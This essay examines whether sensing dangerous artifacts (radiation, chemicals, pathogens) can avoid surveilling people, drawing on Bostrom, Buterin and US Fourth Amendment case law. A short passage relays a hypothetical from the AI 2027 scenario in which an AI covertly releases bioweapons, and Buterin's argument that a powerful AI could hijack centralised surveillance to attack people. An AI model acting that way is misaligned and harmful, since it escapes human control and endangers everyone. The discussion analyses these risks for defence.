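# When monitoring dangerous things becomes monitoring people

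## The idea of watching dangerous things instead of people

Some technologies could let a handful of people do catastrophic harm. An engineered virus is the usual example, and an AI system acting outside anyone's control is a newer one. Punishing the culprit afterwards does little good when the harm is that large, so somebody has to notice the preparations early enough to stop them. This raises the question of whether the authorities must watch everyone.

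One proposal is to watch dangerous things instead of people: the bomb ingredient, the virus in the sewage, the specialised computer chip, the malicious traffic on a network. A society could then guard against the worst weapons without keeping records on its members, but only if watching a thing is different from watching a person. Sometimes the difference is clear, but the two are hard to tell apart when the records cover network traffic, chemical purchases or the location of a sensitive machine.

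### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much-discussed argument for watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). None has been black, which would mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom regards that as luck.

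In the unlucky world, deterrence fails. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which comes to more than ten people in a city of ten million. States would therefore have to catch people while they were still preparing, an ability he calls preventive policing. In his illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

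Bostrom considers controlling the glass and the batteries. He thinks restricting materials is a great way to reduce some threats, but it doesn't help where the ingredients are already everywhere. In his story, the attempt to ban glass still leads to policing people, with raids on homes, paid informants and continuous digital monitoring. This seriously limits any plan to watch things, because the thing has to be rare, or at least distinctive enough for an instrument to tell it apart from everyday objects.

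Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build the tags. He leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way and whether stronger surveillance would be desirable all things considered. He warns that a monitoring system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. For the near term he suggests milder steps in biotechnology: better tracking of key materials and equipment, monitoring of scientists within labs, and stricter checks by suppliers on who their customers are. He lists these together, although tracking a machine affects the scientist who uses it very differently from monitoring the scientist directly. That difference matters little to his argument, which is about whether a measure would stop the attack.

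### Buterin's alternative

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a programme called d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. It would speed up technologies that make defending easier relative to attacking, and would favour those that work without a large central authority. Buterin argues that free institutions do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Better defences also reduce the need to watch people. Fast vaccines leave less reason to go after people for spreading a disease, and secure computers leave less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker. Buterin fears that a government with modern surveillance can let a protest go ahead and then quietly go after the participants.

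Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (January 2025), cites the freedom tag as an example of what people end up with when they want defence but stop caring about decentralisation. He objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He points to the Covid pandemic, which he says research funded by several governments may have caused, and to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne.

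The same essay includes a short story set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and social media analysis have caught the last two potential pandemics early. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it in a single breath or in fifteen minutes' worth of indoor air. Most people carry on as normal and rely on filters and ventilation. The testers pool their data using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that the results reveal very little about any one contributor. The outbreak fades after about 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home after a positive test.

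Even this friendly scenario involves some monitoring of people. People write the social media posts, and a positive breath test reveals something about the person who took it. Two things protect them in the story: they carry the testers themselves, and the system uses cryptography, which Buterin presents as a way to minimise the risk of leaks and abuse, though he doesn't promise to eliminate it.

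Buterin turns to AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one branch of the scenario, an AI system silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin doubts that the release could stay silent if enough places were sequencing the viral material in their surroundings in real time, since this can detect viruses that nobody has seen before. He also roughly estimates how much the spread of an airborne disease could be slowed. Better air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4, infected people learning immediately that they should quarantine by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these give a factor of 18, within his stated range of 10 to 20.

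The numbers are illustrative, but the breakdown shows which measures require information about individuals. A filter removes a virus from the air no matter who exhaled it, without revealing anything about anyone. The threefold factor requires a reading about a particular person. Without that factor, the reduction is sixfold.

Buterin's slogan for this approach is "armor the sheep", as opposed to "hunt down all the wolves". Liberty is only part of his reasoning. He also argues that a powerful AI system could take over top-down defences and use them to attack. A worldwide network of cameras would be very useful to such a system. His optimism depends on three conditions: physical security must be in the hands of local authorities that the hostile AI does not control, the AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. He calls the arguments speculative.

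Some of the sensing he describes is already being built. *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* describes an early-warning system for "stealth" pandemics. Its builders are starting with wastewater and pooled nasal samples, which combine material from many people in one test.

In biology, Bostrom and Buterin recommend many of the same defences, including outbreak monitoring and better air filters. Buterin admits that defensive technology does not work in every domain, but the two disagree about what to do when a dangerous invention has no technical defence. Bostrom holds that only a general capacity for preventive policing could stabilise a world with such an invention. Buterin replies that universal surveillance needs a hegemon to run it, and that without one, more of the defence has to come from making the world less vulnerable. That isn't much of an answer to a bomb made of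 glass and a battery, but it looks like a good answer to viruses.

Buterin would go further than sensors for AI hardware. If liability rules proved too weak, he would support fitting industrial-scale AI machines with a chip that stops them unless several international bodies sign an approval every week. One set of signatures would cover every device, so there would be no practical way to switch off only one owner's machines. He would exempt consumer laptops, partly to avoid "spy chips".

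### What the distinction is meant to secure

An *artifact* here is a made or material thing that can be dangerous, such as a bomb ingredient, a radioactive source, a piece of malicious software or an AI chip. *Artifact sensing* is monitoring meant to detect an artifact or its traces, not to learn about any person. *Personal surveillance* is monitoring that records what identifiable people do, where they are or whom they deal with. American courts have drawn a related distinction, and theorists disagree about whether any such distinction can be maintained.

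A single system can meet both definitions, even if its operators sincerely say that they only care about the chemicals. This is because the first definition depends on the purpose of the monitoring, while the second depends on what the records contain.

People who favour artifact sensing hope, among other things, that it will keep anyone from accumulating files on individuals. The freedom tag comes with privacy protections (blurred body parts, names and faces hidden until an investigation needs them, close oversight of the officers), but it still records everyone's entire life. Artifact sensing is supposed to make that recording unnecessary, leaving nothing to redact or leak.

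Another hope is that monitoring dangerous things would be harder to abuse for political ends. Bostrom himself lists among the drawbacks of surveillance that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. A machine that responds only to plutonium is a poor tool for either purpose, because dissidents generally don't carry any. The authorities should also learn nothing about people without plutonium except that they have none. This is perhaps the most attractive part of the idea, since nearly everybody who passes a detector is in that group.

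### A sensor at a warehouse door

Suppose a city mounts a chemical sensor above the loading door of a shared warehouse. The sensor detects the vapour of one solvent that bomb-makers use, and it logs the time and concentration once a minute. At 14:07 on a Tuesday, the log shows a jump in concentration, but it contains no names.

One sensor reading could lead an investigator to four people by evening. The sensor is fixed in place, so the reading can be traced to an address and its owner. A haulage firm delivered a pallet there at 14:05, and its dispatch sheet shows who drove. The batch number on the pallet's drum leads to the seller, whose invoice identifies the buyer, a maker of floor varnish. The fourth person is the only clerk who was on shift near the door.

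*Linkage* is the step that ties a reading about a thing to a named or findable person. Here it happened entirely outside the sensor, through a property register, a dispatch sheet, an invoice and a staff rota. The engineers could not have prevented it by making the sensor more discreet, because the identifying information was in other people's records.

Now suppose the vapour sensor is too expensive, so the city installs a counter that registers each time the door opens at night, on the theory that bomb-makers unload in the dark. Door openings are a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the thing sought. Because bakers also unload in the dark, the cheaper device will raise far more alarms about harmless people. It also measures when people come and go instead of measuring a substance.

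*Retention* means how long the operator keeps the readings, including those that matched nothing. If the city deletes the readings from each quiet night by morning, little remains. If it keeps them for a year, the log shows when the night clerk arrives, which nights she misses and roughly when her habits changed. The landlord may then ask for the log to find out whether a tenant is trading outside the agreed hours, or the police may want it after a burglary. Using the log for purposes other than the one that justified the system is called *function creep*, and it can happen without any change to the sensor.

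### Five questions

The warehouse example is simple because one imaginary city runs everything. Real systems divide the work among manufacturers, shippers, network operators, police forces and foreign governments, and often have mixed purposes from the start. Five questions make it possible to compare these systems.

1. **What does the instrument read?** It may respond to the dangerous substance itself, to a trace of it, or to a proxy such as heat, weight or the volume of data passing through a cable. The looser the connection with the danger, the more often ordinary life will set it off.

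2. **What ties the reading to a person?** With a sewage sample that mixes the waste of a whole town, linkage would take a good deal of further work. With a device registered to its owner, it takes one lookup. The effort matters because it limits how many people an authority can identify on a slow afternoon.

3. **Who chooses where to look?** A detector at every port gate treats all the lorries alike. Put the same detector in a van, park it outside the offices of an opposition party, and somebody has already picked the people before the instrument takes its first reading.

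4. **What does the operator keep?** This covers the alarms, the non-hits and any identifying details stored with them, and also who else can get at the store. A promise to delete and a machine that cannot store anything are different safeguards, since a later management can withdraw the promise.

5. **What follows an alarm?** In Buterin's story the tester beeps and its owner puts on a mask. In Bostrom's, an officer speaks to the wearer through the tag, asks for an explanation or a better view, and can send a drone or a police unit. Between these lie a second test, a letter, a visit and a search warrant. An alarm that leads only to a more careful test of the same drum may never touch a person at all, while one that sends police to the varnish maker's home has reached him whether or not anyone ever opened a file.

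## A tracked drum, a trained dog and a phone: how US courts drew the line

Since 1983 the US Supreme Court has repeatedly had to decide whether police who were monitoring an object were also searching somebody's private life. The objects have included a drum of chloroform, a suitcase, the outside of a house and a mobile phone. Much of the justices' argument is about how to tell artifact sensing from personal surveillance, though they don't use those terms.

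### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from unreasonably searching or seizing people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects." It also requires warrants to rest on probable cause (roughly, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime) and to specify what the police may search and seize.

Police generally need a warrant from a judge before they conduct a search. If what they do does not legally count as a search, and they seize nothing, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict them, and they could do the same to anybody without suspicion.

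For a long time, whether police surveillance counted as a search depended on physical trespass. In 1928 the Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search because the agents had not trespassed on the defendant's property. It overruled that decision in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which agents had electronically listened to a man's calls from a telephone booth. Since then, police have needed only to intrude on an expectation of privacy for their conduct to count as a search, provided that the person actually holds that expectation and society is prepared to recognise it as reasonable.

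The question usually reaches a court because the police found evidence and the defendant wants it excluded from the trial. The case reports are therefore full of people with drug laboratories, and rarely include anyone who was checked with an instrument and cleared.

### A beeper on the road

*United States v. Knotts* (1983) concerned a beeper, a small radio transmitter that sends a periodic signal. The chemical manufacturer 3M told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals useful for making illegal drugs. Officers watched Armstrong and found that he was now buying similar chemicals from another firm. That firm agreed to let them hide a beeper in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and to sell Armstrong the drum.

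Armstrong took the drum to Darryl Petschen, who drove it into Wisconsin. When Petschen began driving evasively, the officers stopped following him by eye, and at about the same time they lost the signal. A helicopter crew picked it up again an hour later. By then the drum had stopped near a secluded cabin that Knotts occupied. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, the officers got a warrant and found a laboratory with enough chemicals to make 14 pounds of pure amphetamine.

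All nine justices agreed that Knotts should lose. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a driver on public roads shows anyone who looks which way he is going and where he stops. Officers could in principle have followed Petschen by eye the whole way, so the beeper, which Rehnquist compared to a searchlight, revealed nothing private. Knotts did have a reasonable expectation of privacy inside his cabin, but the record contained no evidence that the officers had used the beeper after the drum arrived there.

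The instrument tracked only the position of a drum, but it still led to Knotts because a drum eventually ends up somewhere, usually where someone lives.

Knotts warned that the government's position would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. Rehnquist answered that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever came about, the Court could decide then whether different principles applied.

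### The same device indoors

*United States v. Karo* (1984) began in almost the same way. James Karo and two other men ordered 50 gallons of ether from a government informant, who told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that they wanted it to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the informant's consent, agents replaced one of the ten cans with one of their own that contained a beeper, then had all ten painted to match.

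Over the next few months the ether moved through three houses and two storage facilities before it reached a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. Sometimes the agents learned of a move only by checking the beeper. At Taos they kept their distance to avoid being noticed, and used the signal to confirm that the can was still indoors before they applied for a search warrant.

The Court held that planting the beeper was not a search, since the can belonged to the DEA at the time. Selling the can to Karo was not a search either, because a transmitter that nobody is monitoring conveys no information. But monitoring the beeper while it was inside the Taos house was a search. The signal showed that a particular article was in the house at a particular time, in the possession of the people who lived there. An agent who secretly entered without a warrant to check for the ether would plainly have conducted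 an unlawful search, and the justices saw no reason to treat getting the same information by radio differently.

The beeper worked exactly as the one in *Knotts* had, but that one revealed only what anyone following Petschen's car could have seen. This one revealed whether the can was still inside the Taos house, which nobody outside could see. The government objected that agents can't know in advance whether a tracked object will end up indoors, so they would have to get a warrant every time. The Court found this objection weak.

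Strangely, the ruling on the storage lockers depended on the beeper's imprecision. At the second facility, it showed that the can of ether was on the premises but not which locker held it. Agents walked through the public areas until they smelled ether coming from one locker. The Court held that the monitoring was not a search of the locker and so needed no warrant, but added in a footnote that it would have been a search, and would have needed one, if the beeper had identified the particular locker.

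At the first facility, the agents had also subpoenaed the company's rental records, which showed that Richard Horton, one of the men who had ordered the ether, was renting locker 143. As at the imaginary warehouse, the name came from records that someone else kept.

The Court agreed with Karo's side about houses but still ruled against them. The agents had followed the truck to Taos and noticed the house's windows wide open on a cold, windy day, and the Court thought they had enough evidence for their warrant without the indoor readings.

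The justices disagreed about whose privacy was at stake. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought it belonged to whoever controlled the can. In her view, a homeowner who lets a guest bring in a closed container has no claim to privacy in its location. Justice John Paul Stevens would have gone further than the majority, because a can hidden in the boot of a car is as much out of public view as one in a kitchen. He wanted agents to get a warrant before installing such a device on a private citizen's property. Neither doubted that a can of ether's location could be a private fact about a person.

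### Tests that reveal only contraband

A beeper reveals where a container is, regardless of what is inside. In a separate group of cases, the Court considered the *contraband-only search*, a test that can reveal only whether an illegal thing is present. Such a test would be the purest form of artifact sensing.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), DEA agents at New York's LaGuardia Airport seized two suitcases from Raymond Place, whose behaviour had made officers suspicious in Miami and again on arrival. They drove the bags to Kennedy Airport, where a trained dog sniffed them about 90 minutes after the seizure. The dog reacted positively to the smaller bag and ambiguously to the larger one. The agents kept both over the weekend, got a warrant on Monday for the smaller bag, and found 1,125 grams of cocaine in it.

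O'Connor wrote for the Court that the sniff was not a search. Nobody has to open the bag, lawful belongings stay hidden, and the officers learn only whether narcotics are present. She described the procedure as one of a kind, since the justices knew of no other that was so limited both in how it obtained information and in what it revealed. (She did not discuss what the officers had learned from the ambiguous reaction.)

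Place still won, because holding his luggage for 90 minutes without probable cause was an unreasonable seizure. Even a test that reveals almost nothing can disrupt a person's travel if the police hold their bags for it. O'Connor pointed out that a traveller whose bags the police have taken is technically free to leave, but has to wait for them or arrange to get them back.

A year later, in *United States v. Jacobsen*, the Court applied the same reasoning to a chemical test. Employees of a freight carrier examining a damaged package had found white powder inside eight layers of wrapping. A federal agent tested a trace of it without a warrant and found that it was cocaine. The Court held that the test did not intrude on any legally protected privacy, because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine. The Court also considered the loss of a trace of powder too slight to matter.

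Justice William Brennan objected in *Jacobsen* that this reasoning was far too broad. If the limited result is all that counts, he argued, police could stand on a street corner with a cocaine detector and scan every passer-by, or drive through a neighbourhood scanning every house. No such device existed, but Brennan had identified a real gap in the doctrine, which focuses on what a test reveals and sets no limit on how many people the police may test.

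The US Supreme Court extended the doctrine to ordinary traffic stops in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while he wrote out a warning, a second trooper walked a drug dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, which contained marijuana. The law-journal article *Fidos and Fi-Don'ts* recounts that the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Caballes because the dog had turned a routine stop into a drug investigation without any specific facts pointing to drugs. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stevens wrote that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, and that a sniff during a lawful stop needs no separate justification if it reveals only contraband.

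Caballes had argued that dogs make mistakes. Stevens replied that the record contained no findings to support this, and that a mistaken alert does not in itself expose anything private.

Justice David Souter dissented. He wrote that the infallible dog is "a creature of legal fiction" and cited a study that Illinois itself had relied on, in which dogs under artificial test conditions gave false positives (alarms where no drugs were present) between 12.5% and 60% of the time. Police use a dog's sniff to decide whether to open a car, and when the dog is wrong they go through an innocent person's belongings. Souter therefore thought courts should treat the sniff as the first step of that search.

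Some arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose one car in a hundred contains drugs (the *base rate*), and a dog never misses any but wrongly alerts to 12.5% of the clean cars. Out of 1,000 cars, it would alert to the 10 with drugs and about 124 without, so only about one alert in thirteen would be correct. That proportion improves if officers use the dog only on cars they already have reason to suspect, but *Caballes* removed any constitutional need for such a reason. Stevens was right that the false alarm itself reveals nothing, but it can still lead an officer to search the driver's boot.

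### Heat from a wall and a dog on a porch

The Court has been much stricter about houses. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps pointed a thermal imager at his house from a car in the street. The imager showed that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search. The agents had used a device not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in.

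The government argued that a crude picture of heat revealed nothing intimate. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to sort household facts into intimate and ordinary ones, reasoning that an officer who barely opens the front door and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house. Heat is also indirect evidence of what is happening inside, because lamps and saunas both produce it. Scalia noted that an imager might reveal at what hour the lady of the house took her sauna. When Stevens upheld the sniff of Caballes's car four years later, he distinguished the imager, which can detect lawful activity, from a properly working dog, which cannot.

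In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court held, again five to four, that a detective conducted a search by bringing a drug-sniffing dog onto Joelis Jardines's front porch. The dog signalled that it smelled drugs, and officers later found marijuana plants inside. Under the reasoning in *Caballes*, this should not have been a search, because the dog responded only to contraband. Scalia's majority opinion relied on property instead. The porch counts as part of the home, and although visitors have an implied invitation to walk up and knock, it does not extend to bringing a police dog to investigate.

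In a concurrence by Justice Elena Kagan, three of the five justices in the majority said they would also have ruled for Jardines on privacy grounds, treating the dog much like the thermal imager in Kyllo. Because the majority opinion relied on police bringing the dog onto the porch, it did not settle whether they could use a perfect cocaine detector from the pavement, or from a van cruising the neighbourhood as Brennan had imagined.

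### From following a car to looking up a phone

In all these cases the police took a reading and acted on it. The Court next had to decide how to treat accumulated readings, a question Rehnquist had left open.

In *U.S. v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices thought this was a search, but for different reasons. Scalia and four others relied on trespass, because the officers had physically placed a device on the suspect's property to gather information. The Court considered this consistent with the beeper cases, because in those the transmitter was already in the container, with the previous owner's consent, when the suspect bought it.

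Five justices, in two separate opinions, gave a reason with wider consequences. (Justice Sonia Sotomayor belonged to both groups of five.) They reasoned that people could reasonably expect nobody to be recording their every trip, because following somebody by eye for weeks had always been so laborious that the police rarely did it. On this view, a month of movements can be private even though each movement took place on public roads.

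In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police located a suspect through phone company records rather than a planted tracker. A mobile phone regularly connects to nearby antennas, and the phone company records each connection for its own purposes, such as finding weak spots in its network. Without a warrant, police investigating a string of robberies ordered a carrier to hand over seven days of these records for one suspect, Timothy Carpenter. The records gave his location an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

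The government relied on the *third-party doctrine*, which holds that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The doctrine comes from two 1970s cases, one on bank records and one on dialled telephone numbers. The Court declined, by five votes to four, to extend it to phone location records. People carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes, doctors' surgeries and political offices, and they don't really choose to share their location. The records also cover everyone and reach into the past, so police can choose a person afterwards and look up where he has been, whereas with a beeper they have to pick their target first.

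### Nineteen accounts near a credit union

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a search that targeted no particular person. On 20 May 2019, a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witness accounts and camera footage indicated that he had been talking on a phone as he approached. The police had no suspect, so they turned to Google.

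They used a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. Google had this data from Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had switched it on. A magistrate approved a warrant covering a 150-metre radius around the credit union, and the police narrowed the results in three steps.

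| Step | What Google handed over | Period covered | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle, without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Positions inside and outside the circle, without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | – | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterwards.

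The officers did most of the choosing in this procedure themselves. The warrant did not say how they should pick nine accounts from 19, or three from nine. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in her concurrence that the officers had initially asked for the extra location data and the account details of all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The circle included a church. At the second step, three of the nine traces showed journeys to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital, and a trace that leads to a home can be revealing even without a name attached.

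The Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Kagan, writing for five of the six, argued mainly that everything that had mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. The readings were much more precise, and there were about 720 a day, compared with the 101 a day that the phone company had logged. Users also consulted and edited the record as a kind of diary, so it was more their own than a carrier's logs were.

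The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to matter. Kagan answered that someone may want to keep even one visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer private, and that the limit does little to restrain police who can pick any two hours from a complete archive. In her view, any place that later interests the police, whether a crime scene or a protest march, "has effectively been surveilled" all along. She distinguished *Knotts* as a ruling about rudimentary technology on public roads, and cited *Karo* for the principle that locating something inside a home is a search.

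It also did not matter that Chatrie had opted in. Google repeatedly prompted users to do so, and warned those with Android phones that their devices would not work correctly if they did not. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would have abandoned the *Katz* test, which he thinks nobody knows how to apply. He reasoned that the location data were Chatrie's personal property and so were among the "effects" that the amendment protects by name.

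The Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Richmond to examine probable cause and particularity at each step, without deciding whether the warrant was valid. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held at least the second and third steps unlawful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in New Orleans had already held, in a separate case, that the amendment forbids geofence warrants altogether. Even if the warrant was invalid, the evidence against Chatrie may still be used, because courts can admit what officers find when they rely on a warrant in good faith.

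That was one reason Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined in part, thought the Court should never have taken the case. Another was that the procedure was already obsolete. In July 2025, a year before the Court ruled, Google had moved Location History off its servers and onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such requests. By Google's count, it had received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

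On the merits, Alito argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location in return for a service, just as bank customers give banks their transaction records. The data covered two hours, and the circle centred on a public place. *Carpenter* had concerned a week or more of records that nobody with a phone could avoid creating, whereas most Google account holders did not use Location History. In a short separate dissent, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed.

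The majority's answer on duration is persuasive: a short extract from a complete archive still depends on somebody having kept the archive. Alito is more convincing than the majority on where the principle stops.

### When a record about a device is a record about its holder

Location History is a form of *telemetry*, meaning readings that a device or network sends automatically about its own state or use. Each entry literally describes a phone, but Kagan treated the phone's movements as its owner's. She wrote that a person has a legitimate expectation of privacy in what the service collects about "his cell phone's—meaning his own—movements", and the rest of her opinion depends on that reading.

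Tracking a phone amounts to tracking its owner because people keep their phones close. This was not true of the can of ether, which passed among several people and sat in lockers while they were elsewhere. You would learn little about any of them from a complete log of the can's movements. Its position revealed something about a particular person only once it was in his house. Licensed fishing boats and drones also report their positions, which reveal more about a person than the can's did but less than a phone's.

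How closely a device follows one person therefore matters more than how it is labelled or what its operator wants to know. Phone companies kept their records to improve their networks, and Google used its own to improve its apps, but the records were no less informative about Carpenter or Chatrie for that.

The Court has not extended this reasoning to every revealing record. The old ruling on bank records still stands. Alito thought the third-party doctrine plainly let police get records of somebody's Amazon purchases without a warrant, and that nothing in the majority's holding changed that. If he is right, agents in a case like Karo's would need a warrant to track the ether into his house, but not to get the seller's record of who bought it.

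## Radiation detectors and sewage sampling

Radiation detectors and sewage tests can end up monitoring people, even though they are the likeliest examples of pure artifact sensing. They respond to substances and don't track individuals the way a phone does. A gamma-ray detector can't read a number plate, and a bottle of sewage from a treatment plant mixes the waste of thousands of people. But someone has to decide where the sensors go, and human bodies shed DNA and sometimes give off radiation.

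### Vans outside mosques

*Nuclear Monitoring of Muslims Done Without Search Warrants*, by the journalist David Kaplan (December 2005), revealed a secret search for nuclear bombs in American cities. The FBI ran it with the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, a group of government scientists and technicians who look for hidden radioactive material. Since early 2002, they had measured radiation at more than 100 Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques, homes, businesses and warehouses.

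At the programme's peak, three vehicles checked 120 sites a day in Washington, nearly all of them Muslim targets from a list the FBI had drawn up. The daily checks lasted about ten months and resumed in periods of high threat. Teams also worked in at least five other cities. The teams never obtained a warrant, although they took up to 15% of their readings on private property such as driveways and mosque car parks. One source told Kaplan that colleagues who complained nearly lost their jobs.

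The teams found no bomb. "There were a lot of false positives, and one or two were alarming," a source said. Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *FBI Monitors for Radiation at Some Mosques*, that they had found no suspicious levels, which is hard to reconcile with the source's account unless they meant after follow-up checks. As far as anyone knows, every alarm was false, and nearly all of them must have pointed to a Muslim household, business or congregation. The detectors would have produced false alarms in any neighbourhood, but the list determined who was subjected to them.

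Officials confirmed the programme and defended the choice of sites and where the vans parked. One told Kaplan that the FBI did not target anyone solely because of ethnicity or religion, and that its investigations followed intelligence and evidence of possible crime. Brian Roehrkasse, a Justice Department spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the teams worked passively in publicly accessible areas and had also covered the 2004 political conventions and every other national event. An official defended the use of driveways by reasoning that the FBI could go anywhere a delivery man could. When critics cited the Supreme Court's ruling on thermal imagers, officials replied that their equipment only sampled the surrounding air.

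Another official told Fox News that the teams had driven around storage sheds and car parks at random. That account can't be complete if the sites were chosen using intelligence, though the two officials may have been describing different parts of the programme.

The claim about intelligence is the better defence, and it may well be true. But intelligence about a mosque is largely information about the people who use it, and the FBI had that information before it sent out any vans. The list was full of personal data, even though the readings contained none. The comparison with a delivery man doesn't help much either, because the FBI does not choose 120 addresses a day for him to visit.

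Kaplan also mentions that officials temporarily installed radiation detectors along Washington's highways. These checked every passing vehicle and didn't require a list. But they could not have found a device in a garage, and three vans cannot check every garage in a city, so somebody had to choose which ones to check. The teams could have picked streets at random or started with businesses that handle radioactive sources, and the detectors would have worked equally well.

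### Patients who set off the alarm

A detector at a border crossing avoids the problem of the list because everyone passes through it, but it still flags people, most of them patients. In nuclear medicine, doctors give a patient a small amount of a radioactive substance, either to produce an image or to destroy diseased tissue. Some of the gamma rays the substance gives off escape from the body, where both hospital scanners and security detectors can pick them up.

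In *The Response of Radiation Portal Monitors to Medical Radionuclides at Border Crossings*, Kouzes and Siciliano (2006) calculated that about one American in 2,600 carries a detectable amount of radiation at any time. By far the most common substance, technetium-99m, fades within days. Lutetium-177, which doctors use to treat certain tumours, remains detectable for several weeks, and the Mayo Clinic (2020) reported that patients had faced significant delays at US ports of entry.

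At that rate, a million travellers would include about 385 detectable patients. Smugglers are much rarer. According to *Expectation-propagation for weak radionuclide identification at radiation portal monitors*, an international database records only a few dozen seizures of nuclear and radioactive material worldwide each year, although countries report voluntarily and the true number is higher. When a person sets off the alarm, a recent hospital visit is by far the most likely reason.

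For *Detection at Public Facilities of 131I in Patients*, Bikas, Wu and colleagues sent a survey to about 15,000 members of a thyroid cancer association. They received 621 usable answers from people who had taken radioactive iodine, which collects in thyroid tissue and kills it. Of the 595 who had since tried to pass a security checkpoint, 57, or about 10%, said their radiation had been detected there. Most of those who named the place had been at an airport or a border crossing, but three had been at shopping malls. People whom guards had stopped were probably more willing to answer, so the true rate at the time may have been lower. But the researchers suspected that detectors had since become more common.

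Of the 47 patients who described their treatment by security staff, 38 had to answer questions and 26 had to produce documents. Staff strip-searched two and refused to let two continue their journey. The delay was under half an hour for 27 and more than four hours for two. Most found the staff polite, though nine did not think the staff had respected their privacy. Customs officers at the US border routinely screened the traveller and the car separately and let the traveller go once they were satisfied that only the person was radioactive, according to UPI's *Medical radiation 'alarming'* (2006).

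Bikas and colleagues advise patients to carry a certificate of their treatment everywhere for perhaps four to six months, since patients have set off detectors as late as 95 days afterwards. They also want patients to sign a release that lets clinic staff confirm the treatment to any security agent who telephones. The advice is sensible, but following it means carrying proof of cancer treatment and telling guards about the cancer, even though their detectors measure only gamma rays.

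Better detectors reduce the delays by identifying the isotope, so that an officer can tell medical iodine from bomb material. But the isotope also reveals the treatment or test. Barker, Harris and Zhou (2012), in *Analysis of Medical-Related Radiation Alarms*, sorted several years of alarms at US ports of entry by isotope and medical use: iodine-131 for the thyroid, palladium-103 for the prostate, and thallium-201 for a heart stress test. Their charts name nobody, but the researchers could make them only because officials had kept records of alarms that turned out to be harmless.

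### From a city's sewage to one building

Patients set off radiation alarms one at a time, whereas sewage mixes waste from many people. This makes sewage useful for finding a disease without examining people.

Technicians at a treatment plant typically collect incoming sewage over 24 hours and pool it into one sample, as they did every day at 12 Hong Kong plants in *Cost-Effective Sampling Strategies for Wastewater Surveillance*. A laboratory then concentrates the sample and extracts the genetic material. To test for a particular virus, it can use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of DNA, or of RNA after conversion to DNA. PCR detects only the sequences the laboratory has chosen to look for, so it is a poor defence against a new engineered virus.

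The alternative is untargeted sequencing, in which a machine reads fragments of all kinds of genetic material in the sample and software sorts them afterwards. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public collection of such data, with 1,206 samples from 27 sites and about a billion pairs of fragments per sample.

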